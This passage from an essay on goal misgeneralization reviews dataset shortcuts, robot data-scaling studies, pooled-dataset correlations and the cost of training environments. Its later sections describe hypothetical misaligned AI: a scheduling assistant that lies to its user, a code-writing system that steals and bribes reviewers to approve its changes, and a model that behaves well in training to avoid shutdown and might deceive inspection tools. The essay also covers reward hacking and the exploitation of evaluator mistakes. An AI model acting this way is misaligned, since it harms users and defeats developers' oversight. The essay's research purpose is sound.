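Randomizing the coin's position avoided this problem in CoinRun because the agent could still see the coin. In a film review, however, the words that could serve as shortcuts also determine the label.

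Questions about images are closer to CoinRun. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe VQA2.0, a dataset that added a second photograph to each question in an existing set, chosen so that the answer was different. The question "Who is wearing glasses?" then has two answers, and no combination of its words can decide between them. This works for questions of any length because the answer depends on the photograph, which the designer can change without changing the question. But it doesn't deal with correlations inside the photographs. If the people with glasses are usually also holding books, a model could rely on the book to answer.

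Another approach is to filter the data with a model, deleting the examples that are easy for it. Stronger models have then done well on the remaining examples. On HellaSWAG, a filtered test of common sense, the best score rose from 47% to 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky see this as an arms race in which larger models find subtler correlations. The scores alone aren't enough to confirm this, since a model that understood more would also do better.

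### Which correlations do harm

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing every correlation is desirable, except for social stereotypes, which they think designers should try to remove. If someone asks who the president of the United States is without giving a date, the sensible answer is the current president, even though that would be wrong in a conversation about 2019. A model trained on data that balanced out such correlations would have no default answer.

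In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) treats a correlation as harmful if a feature predicts the label even though changing the feature would not change the label. For example, if reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing" are correlated with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" would leave the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" would not. The correlation with "pizza" is the risky one because other reviewers may dislike pizza, whereas it is hard to imagine reviewers using "amazing" as an insult.

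Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show how much harder the single-word standard is to meet. Suppose 80% of pizza reviews and 20% of sushi reviews are positive. To remove that correlation, the designer only has to make both kinds of review positive equally often. To make every word uninformative, the designer also has to put a negation in exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. People would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". A larger grammar has more conditions like these, so real text almost never meets all of them.

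Eisenstein's distinction leaves the designer with fewer features to deal with, but Eisenstein argues that identifying them takes knowledge of the subject and can't be done from the correlations alone. Some features also don't fit neatly into either category. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that most spurious features in language tasks are ones that the label does depend on. For example, a model that treats the word "not" as a sign of contradiction will make mistakes, but so will a model that ignores it.

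It takes less effort to leave the training data biased and use unbiased data only for testing. Gardner and colleagues suggest collecting training and test data by different processes, so that fewer correlations carry over, and Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend focusing on large test sets rather than large training sets. About 400 balanced examples are enough to measure a classifier's accuracy to within five percentage points, however many correlated features the training data have. But such a test detects only the shortcuts that fail on its examples, and it doesn't stop the classifier from using them.

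### Robots in new places

Robot researchers record people doing a task in many places and train a robot to copy the recorded actions, a method called imitation learning. There is no reward, so the intended goal is whatever the demonstrators were trying to do. Researchers rarely try to list the features that correlate with that goal.

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how a robot's performance depends on the number of places where its training data was collected, in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. People took a hand-held gripper to 32 places and recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each. They used it to pour from a bottle into a mug or to put a computer mouse on its pad, with different objects in every place. The researchers trained robots on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 places, then tested them in eight new places with new objects. Testers scored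 each stage of an attempt, and a perfect attempt scored 1.

The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law, so each doubling of the number of places removed a similar fraction of it. Lin and colleagues predict from the mouse task's curve that an average score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places. Robots trained in 32 places scored about 0.93. If the prediction is right, each doubling removes about 30% of the shortfall, and reducing the shortfall to a tenth takes roughly 80 times as many places. The prediction is a long extrapolation from six points, which end at 32 places, and it assumes that enough places would eventually bring the shortfall to zero.

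Extra demonstrations in the same places stopped improving scores at about 50 per place (400 demonstrations for 8 places, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32). Using several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made almost no difference with 16. This is what we would expect if each place counts as one source of data. Robots trained on 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts in new places across four tasks.

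Outdoor navigation improves more slowly. In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) trained 21 policies on recordings of small sidewalk robots that people around the world had steered over the internet as a game. They varied the number of locations and the amount of data from each, then tested the policies on routes in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana. With the total amount of data fixed at 128 hours, the failure rate was proportional to the number of locations raised to the power −0.229. Doubling the locations prevents about 15% of failures, and halving the failures takes about 21 times as many locations. If this trend continued, reducing failures to a tenth would take about 23,000 times as many.

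The curve showed no sign of flattening at 64 locations. By contrast, more data from the same locations had a negligible effect, and Suomela and colleagues think two hours per location may be enough. The locations were not equally useful, though. Policies trained on one set of eight got stuck spinning in circles on the Kenyan route, and adding more locations fixed the problem.

Other experiments also show that variety matters more than quantity, but their results differ on whether the gains continue. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) trained a cup-stacking robot on 1,000 demonstrations spread over 10 to 1,000 simulated worlds. Performance on 100 unseen scenes kept improving up to 1,000 worlds, even though that left an average of only one demonstration per world. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Choose What to Manipulate* that performance levels off towards an upper limit as the number of kinds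 of object grows. They used at most 16 kinds per task, which is a short range for telling a true limit from a slow power law.

In *π0.5*, Black and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment with homes. They trained a household robot on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct samples the same, and tested it in mock homes on putting away dishes and laundry, filling a drawer and making a bed. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. At 104, the robot did about as well as one whose training included the test homes, so being unfamiliar with the homes no longer hurt its performance much.

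However, these robots had learned from much more than the places on the curve. Black and colleagues' robot did far worse in new homes without earlier training on data from other robots, other tasks and web images. In Lin and colleagues' pouring task, a robot scored 0.90 when its vision network was pretrained on a large image collection and 0.03 when the network was trained from scratch. A few dozen places may be enough only because other training data already supplied most of the visual variety.

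### Which goal the robot learned

In Lin and colleagues' pouring task, the robot finishes by putting the bottle on a red coaster. The same coaster appeared in every place, always about 10 centimetres to the right of the mug, so "put the bottle on the coaster" and "put the bottle just to the right of the mug" agreed in every demonstration and test. The average score of 0.92 shows that the robot was skilled in new places, but it fits both goals equally well. Data from 1,191 places with the same arrangement would also fit both, because the share of places that distinguish the two goals would still be zero.

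One of Suomela and colleagues' comparisons does separate a goal from a correlate. Some of their policies were trained on 25 hours of data from a single location and given the distance and direction to the goal, but tended to ignore that information and repeat the route from training. This worked well on the Kenyan route, where the robot never had to pass the same point twice, so a test there alone would have missed the problem. The Chinese route returned to a central point several times with a different goal each time, and there the robot often set off down the wrong path.

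Policies trained on many locations did better, even though the test locations were new to them. They needed 0.86 interventions per 100 metres of progress, compared with 1.86 for the single-location policies. Their most common failure was still leaving the route, for example by taking a wrong turn at an intersection. Suomela and colleagues suspect inaccurate compass data or a lack of long-term planning, but it isn't possible to tell from the failures alone whether a wrong goal also played a part.

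Suomela and colleagues also addressed a simpler proxy during training. Most of the recordings show a robot driving straight ahead, and policies trained with the standard method learned to drive straight unless they were about to hit something. When the researchers gave recordings of turns up to ten times as much weight, the robots followed their goals better. This has a similar effect to raising the share of data that distinguishes the goal from the proxy, but it requires no new data.

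Experimenters can also test for goals by changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same. Black and colleagues put several objects on a kitchen counter and asked a robot to pick up a particular one. It chose the right object more often as the number of training locations grew, and improved faster with familiar kinds of object than with unfamiliar ones. Wu and colleagues used software to draw a box around the target in the camera image. Their scenes also contained similar objects that the robot had to leave alone, and the best policies succeeded about 85% of the time. These tests show that the robot usually picks the right target from the objects in front of it, but they don't test for correlates that all the targets share.

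### Varying one factor at a time

A new place changes hundreds of features at once, and the experimenter has little control over which. Some researchers therefore measure the effect of each factor separately. *Teach and Grow* (2026), a review of research on how robot performance grows with data, describes a method that fits a separate curve to each factor to estimate where more data would help most.

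Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, asked whether a robot's training data needs to vary factors in combination. If N factors have k possible values each, covering every combination takes k^N settings. Changing one factor at a time covers every value in only N(k − 1) + 1 settings.

A robot had to put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. Five factors varied: the type of fork, its position, the type of container, the height of the table and the texture of its surface. With four values each, the factors have 1,024 combinations, but changing one factor at a time covers every value in 16 settings. A hundred such factors would need 301 settings, so the number grows linearly with the number of factors.

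Gao and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the 16 settings. In the "L" plan, every setting differs from a standard scene in at most one factor. In the "stair" plan, the experimenter also changes one factor at a time but doesn't change it back, so later settings differ from the standard scene in several factors. Gao and colleagues recorded ten demonstrations per setting and, as a baseline, 160 demonstrations of the standard scene alone. They trained robots with and without BridgeData V2, an existing collection of robot demonstrations.

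The table shows how often the robots succeeded with pairs of factor values they had not seen together, and how often they succeeded in two new kitchens.

| Plan | Existing data added | New pairs of values | New kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Yes | 59 of 90 | 24 of 40 |
| L | No | 28 of 90 | 11 of 40 |
| Stair | Yes | Not tested | 31 of 40 |
| Stair | No | Not tested | 0 of 40 |
| Standard scene only | Yes | 22 of 90 | 1 of 40 |

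Varying single factors therefore helped a great deal, but only in combination with the existing data. It also worked better for some pairs of factors than for others. With the L plan and the existing data, the robot succeeded in eight of nine tests that combined a new fork with a new position, but in only two of nine that combined a new position with a new table height. Position and height both change how the robot has to move, so an unfamiliar combination requires a grasp it was not trained on. Gao and colleagues suggest covering such factors more thoroughly than factors that only change how the scene looks.

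The stair plan's advantage in new kitchens probably comes from its more varied combinations. In the L plan, at least four of the five factors always have their standard values, so the robot never trains on two changes at once. In simulation, with five factors of ten values each, the stair plan was the only one that clearly beat random selection.

Gao and colleagues could have covered every pair of values in the same number of settings, 16, by using a covering array for five factors with four values each. But any two settings in that array differ in four factors, so they would have had to make about 60 changes instead of 15. The extra changes make no difference in a generated game, but in a real kitchen the number of changes may matter more than the number of settings, which favours the stair plan.

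### Correlations from pooled datasets

Few groups can record data in hundreds of places, so researchers often combine datasets from many laboratories. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, has more than a million episodes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that combining datasets creates new correlations. Each laboratory has its own cameras, rooms and tasks, so a scene's appearance indicates which dataset it came from, and so which tasks are likely. In a simulator, they told three robot models trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke instead, a task that appears only in a different part of the collection.

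Xing and colleagues analysed 27 of the datasets and found that each one contains little variety and hardly overlaps visually with the rest. The instructions differ less between datasets, because most laboratories record similar tasks, such as picking things up and putting them down. Xing and colleagues suggest that this encourages models to rely on the scene instead of the instruction, since networks tend to learn large differences first.

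They also calculated how strongly an irrelevant feature, such as the camera's viewpoint, predicts the task when two equally large datasets share no viewpoints and no tasks. Their measure runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for complete dependence, and equals

4/(C + 4),

where C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two datasets, in bits. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the measure is 1. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3.

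The measure can be misleading, however, because it falls when there is more variety to predict, even though the viewpoint still identifies a scene's dataset exactly. With four tasks in each dataset, knowing the viewpoint narrows the possible tasks from eight to four, however many viewpoints each laboratory uses. Removing the correlation completely requires some overlap between the datasets.

In an experiment with a real robot arm, a small amount of overlap between training viewpoints helped a lot. Xing and colleagues started with π0, an earlier model related to π0.5, and trained it further on demonstrations of one task from viewpoint A and a different task from viewpoint B. When they asked for the second task from viewpoint A, the robot tended to do the first one, and it succeeded in only 20% of tests with swapped viewpoints. After they added demonstrations with a third object from both viewpoints,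 the robot stopped choosing tasks by viewpoint and its success rate rose to 75%, although it had still never seen either original task from the other viewpoint. Adding computer-generated images of each scene from the other viewpoint raised success from 20% to 55%.

If this works for larger collections, laboratories might not need to record every task from every viewpoint. Recording a few tasks from all the viewpoints could be enough to show that the viewpoint doesn't determine the task. But the experiment had only two viewpoints and three objects, and it changed only one irrelevant feature.

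In another simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, and the success rate on new combinations of viewpoint and task dropped to zero. With two viewpoints, the camera angle had only narrowed down the possible tasks, but with ten it identified the task exactly. They recommend keeping unimportant factors that are hard to vary the same across datasets, and varying the others independently of the task.

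Xing and colleagues created the correlation in these experiments, so they knew which one to look for. They did not identify the correlations that models trained on the full million-episode collection rely on, or which of them matter most.

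## Features that training cannot vary, and what coverage costs

Xing and colleagues would keep some factors the same across robot datasets. Those factors then can't indicate which task to do, but the robot also never experiences them changing. If people record every demonstration in daylight, the data contain no evidence about what the robot will do in the dark.

Some correlated features take almost no effort to separate from the goal, while others remain correlated with it no matter how many levels the designer adds. Correlated features fall into roughly four kinds.

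| Kind of feature | Example | Do more levels help? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free: the generator can set it independently of the goal | Which end of the level the coin is at | Yes, and a few go a long way | Writing the generator |
| Rarely separate: it comes apart from the goal without help, but seldom | A corner that holds the cheese in all but one maze in 10,000 | Yes, but most of them add nothing | Finding or building the rare levels |
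| Fixed: it is the same throughout training | The absence of a pandemic | No | Thinking of the feature, then simulating a change in it |
| Tied to the training process | A person's approval of the agent's work | No, and some make things worse | A better judge |

A feature can change from one kind to another. For example, the coin's position in CoinRun was fixed until Langosco and colleagues made it free by changing the generator.

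### Fixed features

Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice usually met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant may have learned "book a restaurant" instead of "arrange what Alice prefers". When the pandemic comes and she asks for a video call, the assistant pushes for a restaurant and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. Training on another million requests from before the pandemic would not have helped, because none of them would have been made during a pandemic. Shah and colleagues point out that many features are always constant throughout training, such as the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in developed countries.

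Shah et al. (2022) gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every expression had exactly two unknowns, and in each dialogue the model asked the user for their values before giving the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when an expression had none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" It behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question before answering, rather than to ask only for the values it needed. An example with no unknowns takes seconds to write, so the main difficulty in separating these two goals is noticing that such an example is missing.

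A feature that stays the same for longer may also gain influence. When Brown and Young trained agents on two goals in succession, a colour or shape shared by both goals acquired a much higher value than one found only in the second. If this holds more generally, a designer who adds new tasks but keeps a feature fixed could strengthen the proxy.

### When no training situation separates two goals

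Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this situation goal-environment ambiguity. They describe the agent's world as a diagram of variables that affect one another. Training covers some of the probability distributions those variables could have, and the agent may encounter others later. Let U be the goal that training rewards, and U′ some other goal.

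- Training is ambiguous between U and U′ if exactly the same policies are optimal for both goals under every training distribution.
- U′ diverges substantially from U if, under some possible distribution, every policy that is optimal for U′ does very badly by the standard of U.

Suppose a training method may return any agent that is optimal for U under the training distributions. Friedl and colleagues show in a lemma that if training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent U′, the method may return an agent that pursues U′ in new situations.

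To prove this, consider an agent that pursues U′ optimally under every distribution. The two goals have the same optimal policies in training, so the agent's behaviour there is also optimal for U, and the method may return this agent. Under the distribution where the goals diverge, the agent still pursues U′ and performs very badly on U.

The argument holds for any number of levels and assumes that the reward is always correct. Because it also assumes perfect training, it complements the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. In that theorem, a small share α of distinguishing levels can be enough if better training reduces ε, the shortfall that remains after training. When α is zero, even reducing ε to zero doesn't help.

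The lemma's weak point is its premise that training may return any optimal agent. Friedl and colleagues call such a method indifferent and define indifference by what the developers know, so the lemma shows which outcomes developers can't rule out, not which are likely. Real training methods favor some solutions over others. In Cruz and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 needed no counterexamples when the target feature was easy enough to detect. But if no training level separates two goals, the choice between them has to come from something other than the reward, such as the network's inductive bias or a researcher's inspection of its internal computation.

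Alternatively, Shah and colleagues suggest keeping many different functions that all fit the training data and asking a person whenever the functions disagree. They acknowledge that requiring unanimity may make the system too cautious. If thousands of features are fixed in training and some of them are always changing in deployment, the system might rarely act without asking.

### Goals tied to the training process

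In another of Shah and colleagues' hypothetical examples, a company trains an AI system to write software changes. Human programmers compare the changes and click a button to merge the good ones into the product. The company wants useful code, but the system learns the goal of getting people to click "merge". At first, writing useful code is the best way to get clicks. Later, the system finds that it can steal money and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues consider the story quite implausible as written, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out a catastrophe of this kind.

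Moving the coin worked because the reward followed the coin, but here the reward follows the programmer's judgement. If the programmer judges a change correctly, "write good code" and "get approval" earn the same reward, so the task provides no evidence for one goal over the other. If the programmer approves faulty code, the reward favours "get approval". No task that this programmer grades can favour good code over approved code, and a larger variety of tasks will include more that are hard to judge.

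Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this for systems that answer questions. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal for the training reward will give the answers the evaluator expects instead of its own best guesses. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make them elsewhere, an indifferent method may still return such an agent. In their example, an engineer correctly labels code as working or broken. An agent that predicts the truth and one that predicts the engineer's label behave identically until they meet code with a bug the engineer would miss. Unpredictable mistakes may do less damage, because the agent can't learn to exploit them.

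A company can pay for a better judge, for instance by running each change for a month and counting the failures before giving the reward. That would separate "looks good to the programmer" from "works for a month", but "passes the month-long check" would then be a proxy for good code. Friedl and colleagues note that better tools can reveal facts once hidden from developers, but they doubt that developers will ever observe everything of interest.

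The most difficult case is a model that behaves well for strategic reasons. Shah and colleagues describe a very knowledgeable system with an undesired goal. It knows that its developers might shut it down if it behaves badly, which would stop it from achieving that goal, so it does exactly what they want throughout training. It would behave well on any extra levels too, and a level could expose it only by convincing it that nobody could shut it down. A more knowledgeable system would be harder to convince. This example is hypothetical, and it doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a model. Shah and colleagues suggest that tools that examine the model's internal computation might detect the problem, because the model would have to represent the fact that its actions are not what its developers intended. They warn that the model might learn to deceive those tools as well.

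### What a million dollars of computing covers

A designer can at least estimate the cost of covering free features and ones that rarely separate from the goal. In small simulated worlds, that cost is very low. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a maze agent on about 1.6 million levels, by the earlier estimate, in about 40 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor. If the processor rents for $2 an hour, a million levels cost less than a dollar. If a feature separates from the goal in one level out of 100,000, getting a thousand such levels by chance would take 100 million levels, or about $85.

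Tasks for language models cost far more to run. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, forecast that within a year, one attempt at a typical task would take about 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). At $15 per million tokens, an attempt costs $7.50, and 64 attempts at each task cost $480. They assumed that a developer would use each task five times, for a total of $2,400. Their company builds such tasks and would benefit if developers spent more on them, as they recommend. They used the retail price of tokens, which may exceed a developer's own costs.

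Making the tasks can be much cheaper than running them. Researchers now have language models write them:

- For *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a model wrote 1,040 environments, for jobs such as managing email, at a total cost of $80, or about 8 cents each.
- For *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), the cost was $302 for 1,118 tasks that involve operating an app.
- *EnvScaler* (2026) reports about $1 for an environment and 6 cents for each scenario within it.
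- For *Environment Duels* (2026), researchers spent about $4,000 on 200 training environments, or $20 each.

People charge more to build a task. For a 2026 article published by the research organization Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed or corresponded with 18 people at AI developers and companies that sell training environments. Several said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000 and, in rare cases, $20,000. The table shows roughly how many tasks a designer could afford with $1 million if each also needed $480 of computing.

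| Source of the tasks | Cost to make one | Cost with computing | Tasks for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, at the *ClawEnvKit* price | $0.08 | $480 | 2,080 |
| Language model, at the *Environment Duels* price | $20 | $500 | 2,000 |
| People, low price | $200 | $680 | 1,470 |
| People, high price | $2,000 | $2,480 | 400 |
| People, unusually complex task | $20,000 | $20,480 | 49 |

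Cutting the cost of making a task from $200 to 8 cents increases the number of tasks a budget can cover by only about 40%, because most of the money goes to computing. But the generated tasks may well be shorter than the ones Erdil and colleagues had in mind. If computing cost $48 per task, the same saving would allow five times as many tasks.

Even 400 tasks can cover many proxies if each task varies many features. By the survival bound, 400 tasks have a 99% chance of including a counterexample to every one of a thousand single-feature proxies that each fail in about 3% of tasks. But the maze agents needed many more counterexamples than the bound requires, and it is unknown how many today's language-model agents would need.

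When a feature rarely separates from the goal, the designer can either search for the rare tasks where it does or have someone build them. Suppose that a feature separates from the goal in one generated task out of a thousand. At $7.50 per attempt, finding one example by screening costs about $7,500, whereas a person might build one for $1,000, so building is cheaper for a single known feature. But one search can cover many features. If eight features each separate from the goal at that rate, screening a thousand tasks should find about one example of each for $7,500, while building eight examples costs $8,000. A search also works for features that nobody has named, as long as the designer can tell a task that exposes a proxy from one that is merely too hard.

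### Tasks that separate the goals but teach nothing

A distinguishing task may still have no effect on training. In a common method for training language models, the model attempts each task several times, and the training algorithm reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt follows the proxy and scores zero, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from the task. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TEV* that, in groups of eight attempts, every attempt fails in 66% of groups when each has a 5% chance of success, and in 92% when each has a 1% chance.

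A model that has firmly learned a proxy might depart from it in only one attempt in a hundred. It would then learn from only about 8% of its encounters with distinguishing tasks, so the designer would need 13 times as many. Standard quality checks could make this worse. Barber and Denain report that developers often want a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, because a task that nobody ever solves may be impossible. A developer who applied that rule mechanically would discard the tasks on which the model follows the proxy every time.

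Hu and colleagues address the lack of signal by giving partial credit. Their program creates a complete and correct hidden version of the task, such as a retailer's database, and then corrupts the files the agent receives. Because the program has the correct result of every stage, it can score an unfinished attempt. Partial credit helps with a proxy only if attempts that move towards the intended goal earn more of it than attempts that don't.

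### Paying for simulators and judges

The number of simulated worlds matters too, as the number of homes did for the household robot. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, a website copy used to train agents often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the workplace messaging service Slack.

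Suppose a thousand features are constant within each site, and each disagrees with the goal in one site out of ten. A million dollars buys 50 sites at the lower price, and on average about five of the features will agree with the goal in all 50. At the higher price it buys three sites, which leaves about 730 such features. Reducing the chance that any feature agrees with the goal in every site to 1% takes 110 sites, which cost $2.2 million at the lower price and $33 million at the higher one. Large developers can afford either. Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year. However, the calculation leaves out features that all the copied sites share, such as that no real customer loses money when the agent makes a mistake.

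Generating many environments is easier than ensuring that each one gives correct rewards. In *AutoEnv* (2025), a language model produced environments from 75 themes without human review, at about $4 each. Of these, 66 ran, 64 could also generate levels, and only 45 also passed a reliability check. *GUI-GENESIS* kept the last version of the 17% of tasks that failed the system's own verification. A task that fails verification may still give correct rewards. But if only 1% of tasks distinguish the goal from a proxy, the failed tasks outnumber them by 17 to 1, and a fairly small number of wrong rewards could cancel the effect of the tasks that make the distinction.

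Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said their main concern about quality was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. One said it takes "many many iterations" to get a grader right. Another said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while increasing quantity. Unusual tasks are probably the hardest to grade, because the people who write the graders have thought about them least.

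Hu and colleagues' hidden answer key avoids much of the problem. Each of their environments must also pass eight automatic checks, one of which tries 14 ways of cheating and requires all of them to score zero. But the method needs a program that can produce the right answer in advance, which is possible for a damaged database but not for whether advice was wise.

### The case that coverage stays affordable

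One level can separate the goal from many proxies, so the number of levels needed may grow only with the logarithm of the number of features. This is the strongest mathematical reason for optimism, but it requires features that can be varied independently and does not apply to fixed ones. Learners also seem to consider only a small fraction of the possible rules, as Cobbe and colleagues' results on games suggested, but they may prefer the wrong ones. For example, an agent that strengthens whatever its successive goals have in common has a narrow set of rules, and those rules could centre on a fixed feature.

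Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that searching for levels with high regret should work better as AI systems become more capable and more dangerous, because more capable systems will be better at finding or constructing the rare situations that expose a wrong goal. Their experiments support this within small mazes, where better search methods coped with rarer levels. The argument is weaker for features that the search cannot vary. If no edit can introduce a pandemic, a more capable system will only search the pandemic-free levels more thoroughly. The search would also miss a model that behaves well to avoid being shut down, because such a model incurs no regret.

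Researchers disagree about whether models can generate good enough levels. Erdil and colleagues argue that cheap generation produces less diverse tasks with weaker rewards, and they predicted in August 2025 that leading developers would move away from it. Hu and colleagues' results count against the view that generated tasks must be simple. A capable model took a median of 12 minutes to attempt one of their 1,170 environments, about six times as long as in the most time-consuming earlier collection. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on them matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on the computing and mathematics part of a demanding test when each had five attempts per task. This shows that generated tasks can teach skills, but not which goals the model learned, since the test rewards success in the same way as the training did.

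### Features nobody thought of

Shah and colleagues object that designers must anticipate every relevant kind of diversity. This is too strong for features that vary on their own. The people who recorded robot demonstrations in 32 places didn't have to list the differences between the places. The objection applies fully to features that are the same in every available source. Hu and colleagues label their environments on 19 kinds of variation, including the type of file and the type of damage, but a feature missing from even this careful list may never vary.

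Only some fixed features cause goal misgeneralization when they change, and Shah and colleagues suggest measuring what fraction do. A designer could ask people and language models for a long list of fixed features, then test 300 chosen at random by changing them one at a time. If none caused a problem, the designer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the listed features would do so when changed alone. If the list had 10,000 features, it could still contain nearly a hundred harmful ones, and there could be others that nobody listed.

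Another objection is that a richer world adds entangled features faster than free ones. A simulator with 10 objects and five adjustable properties for each has 50 settings and 45 pairs of objects whose relations might matter. With 100 objects, it has 500 settings and 4,950 pairs. Counting pairs exaggerates the problem, because a program that sets every property independently also varies the relations between objects. But realistic worlds don't allow independent settings, and generators can introduce links of their own. In *AutoEnv*, models scored higher on average in environments where the usual meanings of things were reversed. *AutoEnv* concludes that the reversal itself makes tasks harder, and suggests that the generator had built the reversed environments more simply, so changing one feature had also changed the difficulty.

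Adding a pandemic to the scheduling assistant's training would introduce similar correlations, because restaurants close, friends fall ill and travel stops at the same time. The assistant might learn "arrange a video call when the restaurants are closed", which is no closer to what Alice wants.

An easier remedy is to randomize the goal, as with the coin. The designer could generate requests in which Alice says whether she wants a restaurant or a video call, with each chosen half the time whatever else is happening. "Book a restaurant" would then fail in half of the training tasks, even if none included a pandemic. Training still wouldn't distinguish following Alice's preference from following it except in a pandemic, so Friedl and colleagues' lemma would still apply. But the second rule needs an exception that is absent from training, and a learner that favours simple rules seems unlikely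 to adopt it. The remedy works because the designer can set Alice's preference and knows the right answer. A designer can't do the same for good code and the programmer's approval without a way to recognize good code that the programmer would reject.
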